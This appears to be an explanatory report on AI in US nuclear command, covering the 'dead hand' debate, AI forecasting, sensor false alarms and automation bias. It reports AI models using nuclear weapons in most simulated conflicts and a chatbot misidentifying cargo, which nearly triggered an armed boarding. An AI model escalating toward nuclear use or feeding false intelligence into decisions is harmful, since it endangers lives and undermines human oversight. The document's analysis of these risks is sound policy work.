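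A fixed formula with a bad number in it would cause the same problem without any AI. Staff officers also narrowed the choices long before they had computers, since no president can read hundreds of plans in a crisis. A better tool might even widen the choice by letting planners work out more options in the time available. The objection is therefore weak against decision support in general but stronger against machine learning, because an analyst who can recalculate a formula may be unable to reconstruct why a trained model ranked an option low. People also tend to trust a machine's output under pressure, which would make such an error harder to catch.

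Planners can check the software's results against other methods in peacetime, but they have much less opportunity to do so when revising a plan during an attack. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the advice. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (models that write text or produce images) in assessments that feed into nuclear options. The President's advisers would then know which estimates to question, although disclosure would not correct a bad one.

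NSRI's work can therefore support human decision-makers, as USSTRATCOM promised, and still influence what they decide. This influence matters most with the weapons-effects tools, though no public evidence shows that they have removed or distorted an option.

USSTRATCOM is aware of the problem. In Omaha, Cotton asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into the unexpected behavior of AI models. Such research would suit a university institute, but none of NSRI's known projects is about it. Cotton also said that the command was already using "our university-affiliated research centers" to make its data more accessible and to help with decisions. These probably include NSRI, but Cotton didn't name any. The remark fits NSRI's database work better than it fits any AI project.

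### Whose promise is it?

The promises all come from presidents, Congress, the department and USSTRATCOM's commanders, not NSRI. It is unclear whether the institute has published its own position on AI in nuclear decisions. A contractor can reasonably leave national policy to its sponsor, but it could still explain how its own software behaves, for instance whether the weapons-effects tools ever filter out options and, if so, whether planners can see them.

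## Does AI in nuclear command raise or lower the risk of war?

AI could lower the risk of war in some parts of nuclear command and raise it in others, and nobody has good enough evidence to say which effect is larger. Few specialists want a machine to order a launch, so most of the disagreement is about software for warning, prediction and advice. The boldest argument for automation extended to the launch decision, and one of the two people who made it later worked at NSRI.

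### The "dead hand" proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made that case in 2019 in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", an article on the website of Air University, which the Air Force runs. Lowther did not join NSRI until 2022, so the proposal isn't evidence of the institute's view.

The argument starts from the idea that deterrence works only if an enemy believes the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. These steps take time, and weapons have become faster. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They also feared that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. They thought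 replacing old equipment with newer versions would not give a president enough time to choose a response.

They considered three options that did not involve AI. The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, for instance by moving its land-based missiles onto trucks and trains, but many Americans would die in the first strike. It could attack first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to, which they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could station fast missiles near its rivals to frighten them into arms control, but this would fail if one of them refused to negotiate.

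Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, select the matching response and send the order. This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", which leaders had to activate and meant to use only if they feared losing control of their forces. Lowther and McGiffin's system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the attack. They conceded that AI fails often, and that a program can't learn nuclear war the way it can learn the board game Go, by playing it repeatedly.

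O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected nearly every step of the argument. Over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger, but the Soviet Union posed the same danger decades ago. Since some American missile submarines are always at sea, a surprise attack could not destroy all the forces that could retaliate.

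O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have reliable information. A Go program always has accurate information about the board, but an enemy would try to feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and their networks once fighting began. A system cautious enough to discount doubtful data might do no better than the people it replaced, while a less cautious one might launch by mistake. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or a "Letter of Last Resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers leave aboard missile submarines.

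Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a straw man, because AI was only one of four options. Lowther expected AI's limitations to shrink, and objected that critics demanded perfection from machines but accepted that people err through stress, bias and groupthink. Several layers of checks guard against human mistakes and could also guard against a machine's. Lowther also worried that both the peacetime command links and the tougher backup links might fail before an order got out.

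The best answer to O'Brien's point about submarines is that communication links could fail, since a submarine that survives an attack cannot retaliate if the order never reaches it. But that risk is at least as good a reason for stronger radio links, or instructions left in advance, as for software that picks the response. Lowther was right that AI would improve quickly, and O'Brien's doubts about whether computers could handle even clear data now look dated. O'Brien's point about missing and false data has held up better, because a model cannot recover data that a destroyed satellite never recorded.

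Lowther and McGiffin did not drop the idea. In March 2024 they published "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever".

### AI as a forecaster

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, makes a much narrower case. Peters is acting director of a national security center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peters would never let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but wants military planners to use AI to estimate how an enemy would react to each American option.

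In Peters's example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model might give a 68 percent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent that it does nothing, 10 percent that it destroys the Guam base with a nuclear weapon, and 2 percent that it strikes Hawaii with a nuclear weapon. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

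Nobody could check these estimates. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on 100 different days, we can count whether it rained on about ten of them. There is no such record for attacks on Hainan. The model's estimate for the total chance of a nuclear reply is 12 percent, but if the true figure were 2 percent or 40 percent, planners could not find out. Human experts have no such record either, but planners are less likely to mistake a general's hunch for a measurement. Researchers could test models on conventional crises, which are more common, though leaders may behave differently when nuclear weapons are involved.

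Peters argues that if AI can predict enemy reactions better than people can, refusing to use it would be irresponsible. That seems right, but no one has shown that AI predicts them better.

Peters cites one experiment that gives some reason for doubt, a 2026 study from King's College London in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts between nuclear powers. Peters does not describe how the games were designed, and the figure means little without that information. A high rate would be less surprising if the researchers started every game on the edge of nuclear war or gave the models few ways to back down, and more worrying if the models ignored easy ways out. We would also want to know how often human players used nuclear weapons in the same games.

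Real leaders have never used nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers. So either the games were much harsher than real crises so far, or the models turned to nuclear weapons much more readily than leaders have. The second possibility would matter even if a model only gave advice. A model that predicts China's moves by working out what it would do in China's place may overstate the chance of a Chinese nuclear strike. An American commander who believed that forecast would have more reason to strike first.

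### Time to decide

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say that it would give a president more time. If software interprets the warning data three minutes sooner, the president has three more minutes to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks discussed this idea. Some welcomed it, but participants also worried that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and leave leaders with less time. The government could also create time in other ways, such as by changing its nuclear doctrine, and the participants knew of no official method for comparing those options with AI.

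They saw little danger in using AI for logistics or for predicting when equipment will need repair. They worried more about using it for planning, targeting and decision support, and for predicting an adversary's behavior, which Peters recommends. They were more concerned about results meant to support a rapid decision than about results people can check without time pressure.

Shanahan accepts that AI could make early warning more consistent, help countries verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. But he concludes that the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. He also describes a danger that exists even if no country puts AI in its command system. If AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, a country that relied on hiding them might fear losing them, and would then have more reason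 to fire first in a crisis. Even a false belief that a rival had automated its launch decisions could be destabilizing.

In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) wants the military to put resilience ahead of speed, so that the command system still works when parts of it fail or an enemy feeds it false data. Hays compares the danger of rushed decisions to the USS Vincennes case, in which an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some nuclear safeguards deliberately slow the process so that people can check it, and software built for speed could undermine them. Hays also wants outsiders to audit any AI in the system and commanders to be able to understand how it reached its conclusions.

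AI has entered NC3 more slowly than the debate might suggest. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, although efforts to protect NC3 from cyberattack have continued. This is compatible with Admiral Correll's remark that AI is now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission, since the command does much besides running NC3.

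### A false-alarm calculation

The value of AI in missile warning depends heavily on whether different sensors make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, warning sensors assess 10 million events, such as test launches, fires and glints of sunlight, and only one is a real attack. Each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in 100,000 harmless events.

With 10 million harmless events and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, one sensor would raise about 100 false alarms. It would also have a 99 percent chance of detecting the one real attack. Only about 1 percent of its alerts would therefore be real (0.99 out of 100.99). The share is this low, even though the sensor is very accurate, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

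We could add a second sensor with the same error rates and act only when both detect an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm for the same harmless event is 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. We would expect only 0.001 false alarms in 10 million events, so an alert would be real about 99.9 percent of the time. But the chance of missing an attack would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent, because both sensors have to detect it.

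This gain disappears quickly if the sensors share errors. Suppose one AI model interprets the data from both, and 1 in 100 of the events that cause a false alarm on the first sensor also cause one on the second. We would then expect about one joint false alarm, and an alert would be real only about half the time.

| Arrangement | Expected false alarms in 10 million events | Chance that an alert is real |
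|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 1 | 49% |
| The same, but each sensor has a tenth as many false alarms | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 100 | 1% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to AI. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to tell missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, which could make each sensor much better. But in this example, two improved sensors with a few shared errors are less trustworthy than two worse ones with independent errors. Testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the shared errors. Engineers could keep most of the benefit by using separately built models, trained on different data, for infrared and radar. Hays also warns that automated speed could lead people to bypass the sensors that confirm a first warning, which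 would recreate the situation in the first row.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alert. If officers put the chance at 1 in 10 million, a single sensor's alert should make them about 1 percent confident that an attack is under way. If mistaken intelligence reports had persuaded them that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the same alert should make them about 99 percent confident. A mistake by an AI system outside NC3 could therefore make a false alarm inside it much more dangerous.

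### Automation bias and two ships

A person who reviews alerts can serve as a second sensor. In the example above, a reviewer who recognized 99 of the first sensor's 100 false alarms, and did not dismiss the real attack, would raise the chance that an alert is real from 1 percent to about half. But this works only if the reviewer assesses alerts independently of the computer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can undermine that independence. A reviewer who always defers to the computer leaves the chance at 1 percent, even though a human is formally in the loop.

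Language models may make this worse. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using them spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the answer was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The people studied were not officers trained to assess missile warnings, so the effect in nuclear command could be smaller, or stress could make it larger. According to the materials for the 2025 workshop, people who distrust AI may make the opposite mistake and ignore useful analysis.

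An AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A special operations analyst had written a report that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Troops prepared to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

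CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since a boarding could have led to only a diplomatic dispute. CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately comment.

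The incident closely fits Shanahan's warning about AI in neighboring systems, although it did not involve NC3. People made every decision, and the false claim still got as far as an armed operation. A human check then stopped it, but officials had more time to investigate a cargo than they would have for a missile warning. One incident can't show how often AI makes intelligence worse, because nobody has published a count of the reports it helped analysts get right.

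O'Brien, who opposed the dead hand, used the example of a Soviet cargo ship to argue for AI in intelligence work. In 1962 the United States photographed the Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Meanwhile, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the warheads were probably there. Software that linked the photographs in time could have made a catastrophic invasion less likely. Such software could also indicate a cargo that did not exist, so its value depends on whether someone checks the match against separate evidence.

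### Which objections apply to work like NSRI's?

The arguments against automated launch do not apply to any known NSRI project. The objections to decision support apply to some projects, but in most cases only if someone adds AI to them.

Planning software is the most exposed, because staff using an AI model to revise options during an attack would be prone to automation bias and have little time to check its results. NSRI's deterrence model, MADAM, also addresses the task that Peters wants to give to AI, and its predictions would be just as hard to check, whether or not it used AI.

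If two planning tools use the same wrong database entry about a target, their results may agree, and an analyst could mistake that agreement for confirmation. Modernizing the database could reduce this risk if the new system recorded where each entry came from and flagged entries that rely on a single source.

The false-alarm argument barely applies to AI-enabled radios, because a radio that picks a frequency does not judge whether an attack is under way. Hays thinks AI could help the command system by detecting jamming and rerouting messages faster than people can. The main danger is that a warning or an order arrives late or not at all. If many radios used the same model, an enemy who learned how it chose frequencies might be able to jam all of them at once.
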